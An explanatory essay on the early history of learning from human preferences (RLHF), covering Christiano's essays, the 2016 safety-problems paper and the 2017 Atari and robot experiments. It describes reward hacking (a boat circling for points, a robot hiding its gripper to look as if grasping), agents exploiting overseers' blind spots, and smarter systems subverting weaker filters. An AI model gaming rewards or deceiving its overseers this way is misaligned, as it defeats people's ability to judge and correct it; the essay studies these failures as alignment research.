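# How early research on learning from human preferences described its method: a solution to alignment or a component of one

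## What is training from human feedback, and what would make it a solution to alignment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a separate neural network learns to predict which samples they will prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways that this network scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the method's flaws. By then, RLHF had become the central method for finetuning large language models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it.

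The modern version comes from a small group of people at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and at DeepMind, including Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method worked on video games and simulated robots. Much the same people soon proposed more elaborate schemes. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains a system on the answers of a person who has copies of that system to help. Geoffrey Irving led work at OpenAI on debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. At DeepMind, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described recursive reward modeling, in which agents that have learned simpler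 tasks help a person evaluate the next, more capable agent.

"RLHF" was not yet the usual name for the method in early research. The 2017 paper's title uses "human preferences", the DeepMind group wrote "reward modeling", and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei spelled out "RL from human feedback". The label is now also applied to earlier work. The RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* uses it for the 2017 paper and begins its history of the method with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions.

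Critics attack RLHF as a failed plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues mainly that people cannot give good enough feedback fast enough. Defenders, including some of the original authors, answer that nobody offered RLHF as a complete plan. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critical essay, partly concedes this, saying that everyone working on RLHF acknowledges it will probably fail on superhuman models. Whether RLHF falls short is a technical question, separate from whether its authors ever claimed it would be enough. The papers that a few people wrote between 2016 and 2020 can largely settle the second question, provided one reads words like "scalable" and "solution" as they meant them.

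### Learning a reward instead of writing one

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent (a program that acts) receives an observation from its environment, such as the current screen of a game, and chooses an action. In the standard set-up it also receives a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. The designer can specify the goal only through the reward. This is easy in Go, where the reward can depend on who wins. Most useful tasks have no built-in score, so the designer has to write a function that computes one.

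Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described how a reward function can go wrong in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets and get nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way down the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

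This is called reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through loopholes in the process that determines the reward, without doing what the designer intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that bad rewards have general causes, so failures like the boat's can't simply be put down to a careless choice of benchmark. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot can check whether the office is clean only through its own sensors, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can get the same reward by closing its eyes. The designer might instead notice that good cleaners use a lot of bleach and reward the use of bleach. Bleach use goes along with success until something optimises hard for it, and then the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

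Some goals are also very hard to write down, although anyone can recognise them. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray describe spending two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The function they published had a term for backward roll, multiplied by one plus 0.3 times the robot's height, with smaller weights on two further terms. It worked, but the backflip was much less elegant than the one a robot learned from a person who only compared video clips, for less than an hour. Scrambling an egg, an example from the 2017 paper, is harder to specify than a backflip, because it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would even be a candidate.

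RLHF replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. The overseer is the person whose judgments supply the training signal, with or without help from AI systems. In the 2017 version, the overseer watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A network called the reward model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions are used to reward the agent. Christiano and colleagues called this network a "reward predictor", but "reward model" is now the usual name. As the agent trains against the reward model, its behaviour changes, and the overseer compares clips from a small part of the new behaviour. The overseer never has to write down the goal or demonstrate the task, and only has to recognise good behaviour.

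### What counts as alignment

Leike and colleagues gave the most useful definition here. They defined the agent alignment problem as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" A solution is a policy that produces such behaviour. They considered only one agent and one user, and left aside whose intentions should count and how to combine different people's intentions.

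By that definition, the boat in the lagoon is misaligned, while the backflipping robot is aligned for its one task. So it makes little sense to ask whether a method "solves alignment" without specifying the tasks and how capable the agent is. Critics often use "alignment" to mean something much larger. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* uses it to mean steering a world-transforming conflict between AI systems towards human flourishing. A method could make every household robot obedient without addressing that problem.

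For RLHF to produce an aligned policy, the overseer's judgments have to match the user's intentions, the reward model has to match those judgments (including on behaviour that nobody has yet compared), and the agent has to do what the reward model scores highly. More data and better algorithms can in principle improve the reward model and the agent, but they don't help an overseer who cannot tell good work from bad. In 2017, OpenAI reported a small example of this problem, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators as if it were grasping the object. The researchers could draw lines on the scene to help people judge depth. Much of the dispute about RLHF concerns tasks for which nobody knows a similar way to help overseers judge the work.

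### Two meanings of "scalable"

These authors used the word "scalable" constantly, and they used it for two different things.

In one sense, a method scales if it needs so little human time that it remains practical on large learning problems. Amodei and colleagues introduced "scalable oversight" with this meaning in 2016. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray cellphone. The people in the office know what they have lost and could answer correctly if the robot asked, but it cannot ask about every object on every training run. The research problem is to train systems with few such answers, for instance by learning which easily obtained signals predict them.

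The other is oversight beyond human judgment. A method scales in this sense if the training signal stays sound on tasks that an unaided person cannot evaluate. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's examples of tasks "beyond human scale" include designing a transit system, making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can take in enough of a large network to tell whether an agent is defending it well. One could judge an economic policy by economic growth several years later, but an agent that gets feedback so rarely will learn very slowly.

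A rough way to separate the two problems is to ask whether the same overseer's feedback would become good with unlimited time and patience. For the cellphone, it would. For harder material, it may not. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had as long as they liked. The boundary is still blurry, because a judgment that would take an expert ten years is available in principle but not in practice. The two problems are also connected, because if each good judgment takes a person and several AI assistants a long afternoon, learning from few judgments matters even more.

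Use of the term "scalable oversight" has since moved towards oversight beyond human judgment. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, took it to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the 2016 and 2022 definitions one after the other, though they describe different problems. Casper and colleagues combined the two, defining the term by limited resources but attributing the difficulty of scalable oversight partly to superhuman systems.

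This makes the older papers easy to misread. Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that their techniques "can be economically scaled up to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems". They meant the money and hours that human feedback required, but someone who learned the vocabulary from Bowman or Engels could take it as a claim that human preferences can keep the most powerful AI under control. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. According to a footnote, a day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and the human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. "State-of-the-art" meant agents that played Atari games and moved simulated robots, whose behavior a person could judge by watching a clip. The conclusion is true of how little money and time the feedback took, but it doesn't address whether people could judge harder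 tasks.

A reader could make the opposite mistake with the 2018 DeepMind paper, taking a very ambitious aim for a remark about labelling budgets, by assuming that its terms mean what they did in the 2017 paper. Leike, Martic and Legg worked on both papers, and both list scaling and economy as desirable properties. In 2017, the method was to scale "to large problems" and be economical with the user's feedback. In 2018, "scalable" meant that it should keep working for agents with superhuman performance across many domains, and "economical" meant that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than unaligned ones.

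### Four claims and how to tell them apart

A text can claim roughly four things for a method like RLHF.

- It is a complete solution: it suffices, with nothing further needed, even for agents more capable than their users.
- It is a candidate solution, which might suffice if researchers can solve certain problems that the text names.
- It is a component, a part that some larger scheme needs in order to work.
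- It is a stopgap, which works until systems outgrow it. Leike and colleagues used this very word for any alignment method that fails to scale along with the agents.

Some of these are compatible. RLHF with unaided human raters could be a stopgap on its own and a component once AI systems help the raters. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports a similar distinction by the researcher known as Davidad, who considers the "Vanilla-RLHF-Plan", roughly what ChatGPT used, insufficient for alignment, but "Broadly-Construed-RLHF" a potentially useful building block. Classification is harder when a larger scheme consists mostly of the same method applied repeatedly, as recursive reward modeling does. One can fairly call the basic method a component and the whole scheme a candidate solution.

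The authors seldom explicitly chose one of the four. In 2017 OpenAI called removing the need for hand-written goals "one step towards building safe AI systems", which rules out a complete solution but fits any of the other three. It is more helpful to ask the same three questions about every text: what the authors wrote about tasks that people cannot judge, whether they named a further scheme for such tasks, and whether they claimed anything about systems more capable than people.

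If the researchers admitted the limit and named a scheme that builds on RLHF to get past it, they were offering a component. If they claimed that RLHF alone could align superhuman systems, they were offering a complete solution, or a candidate for one if they attached conditions. If they did none of these things, their position is harder to determine. They may have seen no problem, or they may just have had no room to discuss it in a paper about Atari games. In that case, their other writings from the same months are better evidence.

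The question about capability is easy to get wrong, because a system can outperform people at a task that people can still judge. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported superhuman results on Enduro, a driving game in which the player overtakes other cars. The person comparing clips of the game did not need to drive that well, only to see which car was getting past the others.

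## What did researchers expect of human judgments before the 2017 experiments?

The best evidence of what Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, expected from human feedback is a rough scheme he published in December 2014 for overseeing systems smarter than the person in charge of them. He was already worried that direct human judgment would stop being enough, and had an idea of what to do about it, about two and a half years before the paper reported the first large experiment with RLHF in June 2017.

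Other researchers had already trained agents on human judgments, but they faced a practical problem. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of feedback, which people give slowly and at high cost.

### Scores and comparisons before 2017

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who introduced TAMER in 2008, had people watch an agent play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval. The system learned to predict these signals and chose the action it expected to get the most approval. It didn't add up expected future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. This makes learning fast, but the agent depends entirely on the trainer's foresight.

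Other groups used comparisons, since people often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to score either one. Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) trained policies on preferences between actions. One of their test cases was a simulated cancer treatment, where a conventional reward function would require assigning an arbitrary number to a patient's death. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag (2012) used comparisons between whole runs of behaviour, and their algorithm chose each new run so that comparing it would be informative. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for a cancer simulation and for Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) also selected their questions carefully, but used pairs of short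 trajectories, similar to the clips in the 2017 experiments.

Much of this work replaced the person with a simulated evaluator, a program that had access to the right answer and sometimes made random errors. This is a sensible way to measure how many questions an algorithm needs. But because the program always had the answer, the experiments couldn't show what happens when a person doesn't understand the task they are judging.

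### Good judgments that cost too much

Amodei, Christiano and colleagues published their list of safety problems in June 2016. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly from poor data. They used the term "scalable oversight" for cases where designers can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often.

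*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. This gives the robot more opportunities to hack its reward, because the user might catch tricks in a thorough inspection that they would miss at a glance.

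To study this, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is still judged on all of them. Training an ordinary algorithm on only the labelled episodes would generally be very slow. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes so that the agent learns almost as quickly as if every episode had a label. The version they found most interesting also lets the agent choose which episodes to have scored. They credited much of the idea to an informal essay on Christiano's blog.

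The robot in their example might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed evaluation quite well, and later that checking for dirt predicts it almost as well and takes even less effort. They thought this would also discourage cheating. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the real reward, so the robot has a reason to keep the easier signal accurate. This works only if the detailed evaluation includes looking under the rug, which they did assume, since they described the true approval signal as sparse but reliable.

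The first method that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested in 2016 was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing, with some allowance for the model's uncertainty. The paper also suggested a sequence of experiments. Researchers could start with a simple control task such as balancing a pole, with rewards on a random 10% of episodes, then move to Atari games, and then have a person supply the rewards directly for something like robot locomotion. This is close to a plan for the 2017 paper, which needed little human labelling and so offered an answer to the 2016 paper's question of how to train a system with limited oversight. Even on that question, the 2016 paper described an effective method as "a strong first step towards providing scalable oversight".

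"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closer to the other kind of scalability when it discussed reward hacking. A reward function is usually fixed while the agent looks for its weaknesses. The paper suggested replacing it with a second agent, which would search for behaviour that the system scores highly and a human would score low. This second agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the one it checks. The paper didn't discuss how to get such an agent.

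*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also did not claim that human judgment would be good enough for superhuman systems. It deliberately avoided superintelligence because accidents could be discussed productively without it and extreme scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation. We can therefore infer little from the paper's silence about what the researchers believed about judging superhuman work. Later surveys can make this harder to see. *AI Alignment* (2023) credits the 2016 paper with the term "scalable oversight" but adds the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour to that paper's concern with cost, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) leaves cost out of its definition.

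### Agents that seek approval

Christiano's own essays dealt with both problems from the start. On 1 December 2014 he described "approval-directed agents", using a person named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate the action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A conventional goal-directed agent would instead choose the action it expects to lead to the best outcome according to its goal.

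Arthur, the agent, chooses each action by predicting how much Hugh, the human overseer, would approve of it. In one version, Arthur learns to make these predictions from ratings that Hugh occasionally enters. A reward model plays a similar role in RLHF to Arthur's predictions, though it usually scores stretches of behaviour, which a separate learning algorithm then tries to improve.

Christiano liked the scheme mainly because he expected its failures to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave lazily, and someone will notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the mistake. Christiano also pointed out that designers wouldn't have to settle everything in advance, because Arthur has reason to correct his own design if Hugh would approve of the correction.

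Christiano acknowledged that the agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and the human, Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make. In chess, Arthur should play good moves, which may differ from the moves Hugh thinks are good. A more dangerous version of the problem is that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find exactly those actions. Christiano hoped to avoid this by applying approval to the agent's internal reasoning as well, so that Hugh would disapprove of a search for his own mistakes. He called learning approval from examples promising but wrote that he wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

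On 21 December 2014, Christiano followed with a plan for dealing with Hugh's limits, which he called bootstrapping. The idea was that a weak agent, if it thinks for long enough, can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still, and so on. In practice, Hugh could consult Arthur while deciding how to rate Arthur's actions. As Arthur learns from these ratings, the two together become a more capable overseer, which then rates Arthur's next actions. The plan already had the basic structure of iterated amplification, but Christiano had no worked-out algorithm and no experiments.

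Another early essay turned the idea into a protocol. The system usually acts without consulting anyone, but with some small probability it sends a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. The operator can use as many automated assistants as needed, all trained the same way, to look for faults in the proposal. If the system tries to mislead the operator, a second learning system can rebut it, which is a little like debate.

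In the same essay, Christiano defined "scalability" as continuing to achieve the desired effect, at acceptable extra effort, as the underlying learning algorithms become more capable. This is very different from needing only a few labels. His standard for success was that an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people could automate, without needing many more resources, and in a way that fits the operator's preferences. For example, if someone could train an AI to design a rocket because a rocket helped it make paperclips, an approval-directed system should be able to design the rocket too, without side effects the operator would dislike.

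Christiano thought programmers could write the code straight away, but he didn't expect it to perform well in most domains and wasn't sure it would stay safe. An earlier version had included "watchdogs", filters less intelligent than the main systems, which screened messages before the operator saw them. He dropped them when he realised that the more intelligent systems might communicate implicitly with the filters, so the filters' limitations guaranteed nothing. He said this might be a bad sign of more surprises to come.

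### Why the overseer has to know more than the agent

On 30 May 2016, shortly before the list of safety problems appeared, Christiano published an essay on the reward engineering problem, a term he took from Daniel Dewey. The essay contains his clearest early argument about when human feedback can be trusted.

Christiano asked how to reward an agent, A, trained by reinforcement learning, so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions. After each episode, we look at a record of what A did and give it a reward between 0 and 1. Christiano made the generous assumption that we can consult another agent, H, as often as we like, and that H is smarter than A and makes good decisions.

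The assumption leaves aside whether the evaluation is practical. Christiano acknowledged that it might require far too many resources, so he wanted to combine it with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He was now treating the quality of a judgment and the resources it required as separate research problems.

The simplest answer is direct supervision. H looks at the record and says how good it is, or compares two records and picks the better one. This is essentially RLHF with an idealised overseer. His argument about it goes roughly like this:

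1. Training makes A do whatever H will rate highly. If H fails to recognise some good behaviour, A gains nothing from it.
2. Suppose H is better informed than A about what is good. Then A can't tell in which direction H's rating of a particular action will be mistaken. Its best guess at H's rating is the same as its best guess at how good the action is, so trying to get a good rating amounts to trying to do well.
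3. Suppose instead that A knows something relevant that H doesn't. Now the two guesses can differ, and training favours the action that A expects H to rate highly.
4. Direct supervision is therefore reliable only if H is better informed than A about what is good.

Christiano gave the argument in words, but step 2 corresponds to a standard result in probability, the law of iterated expectations. Let G be how good an action is, and let H's rating be its honest estimate of G. If H knows everything that A knows, and both start from the same beliefs, then E[E[G | what H knows] | what A knows] = E[G | what A knows]. The rating A expects H to give therefore equals the quality A expects the action to have. The equation can fail if A knows something that H doesn't.

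Christiano argued that H being smarter than A doesn't guarantee what step 4 asks for. A is unusually well informed about its own actions because it carried out the computation that produced them, and H may have no access to that computation. Suppose we ask A to draw an original picture, and A copies an existing one with a few changes. A needs only one picture to make the copy, but H might have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to establish that it isn't a copy. If H sees nothing suspicious and gives the drawing 0.95, when a copy deserves 0, then A can expect 0.95 for a drawing it has every reason to think worthless, and it will learn to copy.

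H needs an advantage over A only in whatever bears on the evaluation, so an overseer can still train a system to outperform it at a task. The Enduro agent became superhuman, but everything that mattered for judging its driving was visible on the screen. Training might not go wrong even without that advantage, since A may never find the behaviour that H overrates, but we lose the reason for expecting a high rating to mean good behaviour. More capable systems will presumably know more things that their overseers can't check, so this reason gets weaker as they improve.

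Christiano's main remedy was to show H how A had reached its decision. This can be easy if A uses an attention mechanism, which records the parts of the input it draws on, because we can then tell H which painting A was looking at. It's much harder if A has memorised the painting in its weights. One could train A to explain itself, for example by pointing out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it learned from, but a truthful explanation will sometimes lower A's rating, so this goal conflicts with training A to get high ratings. Christiano hoped that the same transparency would stop A from exploiting H's biases, because H could discount an action if H knew that A had chosen it to exploit them.

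He also considered having A imitate H instead of using ratings, but A may be unable to do so if H is more competent. In his example, H stacks blocks quickly and the tower falls 1% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower falls every time it works at that speed. A should stack slowly, but H never does, so A has no slow example to copy. Imitation may not solve the copying problem either, because a system that checks whether A's pictures look like H's may also fail to detect a derivative picture.

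The other alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which we infer a reward function from H's behaviour and train A on it. Christiano objected that if the inferred reward is a learned function that takes in a record of behaviour and outputs a score, then it is itself a direct supervisor, with the same weaknesses as any other. The objection applies almost unchanged to RLHF, because a reward model is exactly this kind of function. So a year before the 2017 paper, its first author had explained why learning the reward wouldn't, by itself, solve the problem of an overseer who knows too little.

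He still considered human feedback a possible approach. He thought people probably couldn't use reinforcement learning to train robustly beneficial agents without solving reward engineering, and that a solution could be the basis for trying to solve the whole alignment problem. He considered direct supervision more promising than inverse reinforcement learning unless someone found a better way to represent the reward. But his argument started by assuming an overseer smarter than the agent, and people would need help to fill that role for a superhuman system.

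### Where a stronger overseer might come from

In a 2 October 2016 essay on capability amplification, Christiano wrote that we don't want powerful systems to take only actions that look good to humans, because we want them to improve on human judgment. He also wrote that we can't wait years or decades for results to use in training.

Capability amplification means using a weak policy to build a better one, usually by spending more time and running it many times. Suppose a question-answering system can't tell us whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person can still work it out with the system's help by asking how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concluding that sugar is about six times more soluble.

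The amplified system is slow but more capable, so it could serve as H, the overseer in reward engineering. It can supervise the training of a faster agent, which the person then uses to build the next amplified system, and the cycle repeats. At each stage, the overseer is supposed to remain more capable than the agent it is training. The 2018 paper on iterated amplification implemented this cycle as a working algorithm.

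Christiano wasn't confident that amplification could go on indefinitely. He imagined writing a very good textbook on general relativity using many copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, with each copy working for only one day. A day may be too short for any copy to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across a large number of them, who would need to cooperate to write correct sentences about it. He called this a hard problem. If amplification stalls at such a point, the overseer stops improving, and the argument for trusting its feedback no longer applies to more capable agents.

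He also thought amplification looked less tractable than the other problems he had described and was probably a poor topic for machine-learning researchers. He recommended it to people with a more philosophical focus. This may partly explain why the first big experiment was about learning from a modest amount of human feedback, which machine-learning researchers already knew how to study, although the essays don't mention any such plan.

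On 19 November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to a superhuman version. His example of what could go wrong was an automated, for-profit organisation run by a powerful learning system. It might make cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy and manipulate people, and its shareholders would have no ready way to make it represent their interests. According to Christiano, nobody had a way to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes rather than to optimise "some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal".

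That partly described the gap that RLHF filled seven months later, but the essay was about systems much more powerful than their owners. Christiano's argument from May still applied to those systems, and a reward learned from the owners' unaided judgments would also miss whatever the owners had failed to notice.

The most direct evidence of how Christiano combined these ideas is a set of slides from January 2017, about five months before the RLHF paper (Christiano, 2017). The slides present a method for "bootstrapping reward functions" and link to code for ALBA, his name for an explicit version of the proposal. An expert first trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions. The remaining steps repeat this with stronger agents. The slides list expert feedback as one way to do the first step, along with imitation learning and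 inverse reinforcement learning. A slide of unsolved problems includes robust learning, semi-supervised learning and the requirement that the expert train a weaker agent. The function in the sample code is named "hopefully_aligned_agent".

In the slides, human feedback is an optional component, since imitation could replace it. The bootstrapped scheme as a whole looks more like a candidate solution, because Christiano meant it to keep working as systems became more capable and named the problems that stood in its way. This is evidence of Christiano's views, but little evidence of the views of Leike, Martic and Legg at DeepMind, who worked with him on the 2017 paper.

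Other people doubted that the larger scheme could work. One objection is that it may not make sense for an agent to become more capable while staying "aligned" in the same sense, since it will meet situations in which nobody has settled what good behaviour would be. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a later critique of ALBA and its successors, objects that the proposal has many free variables. Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and the critique finds no consistent set-up in which the whole scheme works. If that is right, Christiano didn't have a working plan for superhuman systems in 2017. But the critique is aimed at amplification, and it assumes that his approach to such systems was more than asking people to rate what they do.

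## What did the 2017 paper on human preferences show, and what did it claim?

In his slides of January 2017, Christiano listed expert feedback as one of several ways to train the first, weak agent in a larger scheme. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published on 12 June 2017, dealt only with learning from feedback. Christiano and colleagues showed that a few hours of human comparisons could train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, on tasks where a person could usually see within seconds which of two clips was better. They connected this work to worries about misalignment, but most of their claims were about how much human feedback the method needed, and they didn't mention the larger scheme.

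### How the algorithm works

The algorithm trains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, which takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
- A program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the overseer to compare.
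- Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons that the overseer has made so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps practising while the overseer looks at clips. Whenever the reward model changes, the agent's goal changes slightly. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. They used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots.

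Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The overseer can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell", so the reward model isn't trained on them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that turns its numbers into a prediction of the overseer's choice. Add up the predicted rewards over every step of clip 1 and call the total R1, then do the same for clip 2 and call it R2. The predicted probability that the overseer prefers clip 1 is

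P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess are similarly used to estimate the chance that one player will beat another, based on the difference between their ratings.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability that the overseer prefers clip 1 is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the totals matters. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, which is one reason the researchers rescaled the rewards before training the agent on them.

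People also make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the overseer's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the overseer picks clip 1, 1.23 if the overseer picks clip 2, and 0.79, the average of the two, for a tie. The assumption about random answers matters most when one clip looks far better than the other. If the totals differed by 10, a mistaken click would add about 10 to the loss without the assumption, but only about 3 with it. Training is then less likely to distort the reward model's other predictions to fit the mistake.

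This allowance works for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Christiano and colleagues treated the reward as a hidden factor that explains the human's judgments, so in training, good behaviour is whatever the overseer tends to choose. If overseers keep making the same mistake in the same situation, the reward model that best fits the data will have learned that mistake.

The researchers trained several reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of the models' normalised outputs. The program also used the models to choose which pairs to show the overseer. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. The researchers called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement between the models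 shows only uncertainty about which option the overseer will choose. It won't flag a pair on which the overseer is reliably wrong, because all the models can learn the same error.

The overseer gives feedback most often at the start. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an agent with a randomly initialised policy, and for the Atari games the first 500 did. The overseer then gives feedback less often but doesn't stop, because the agent keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged.

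### What the agents learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. They could then use the real score to measure how much the agent had learned from comparisons alone. They also tried to remove other clues about the goal by blacking out the score in all seven Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro. For the same reason, they no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over, because the ending revealed information about the task.

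"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared training on human feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward, and with training on feedback from a simulated overseer that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward.

On eight simulated-robot tasks, such as making a robot run or keeping a pendulum upright, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real reward. Except on one task, Ant, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. They were better on Ant because the instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which was a useful hint for learning to walk. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the real reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, which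 makes learning easier.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Enduro was an exception. In that game, an agent that explores randomly rarely passes another car, so it rarely gets a reward. The human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the standard algorithm the researchers used for comparison.

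With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. This is the benchmark result closest to the problem in Christiano's essays, because real people failed to teach a game that an overseer who always knew the answer could teach. It's a mild case, though, since people can understand Qbert and longer clips might have fixed the difficulty.

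In DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Breakout and Qbert. The paper doesn't report such a failure on Breakout, but the Breakout scores it discusses came from simulated labels, so both accounts may be right. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, while the researchers averaged the other results over three or five runs.

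The researchers cared most about tasks with no reward function. They trained a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI reported that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars using about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

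The authors themselves gave the feedback for these new behaviours. This is easy to miss in DeepMind's announcement, because Leike and colleagues mention the backflip in the same sentence as the claim that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough.

### What people had to judge

The paper's appendix reproduces the instructions for the contractors who labelled most of the benchmark tasks. The instructions told them to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, then choose the clip in which "better things happen". They also included a short guide to what was good and bad in each game. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. For the one-legged robot, the most important thing was for its centre to move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker.

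So the contractors already had the goal in writing, and they used clicks to pass on to the agent something the researchers could state in a sentence or two. This was a fair test of whether people can teach an agent a goal through comparisons with little human feedback, but not of whether they can judge work when nobody can tell them what to look for.

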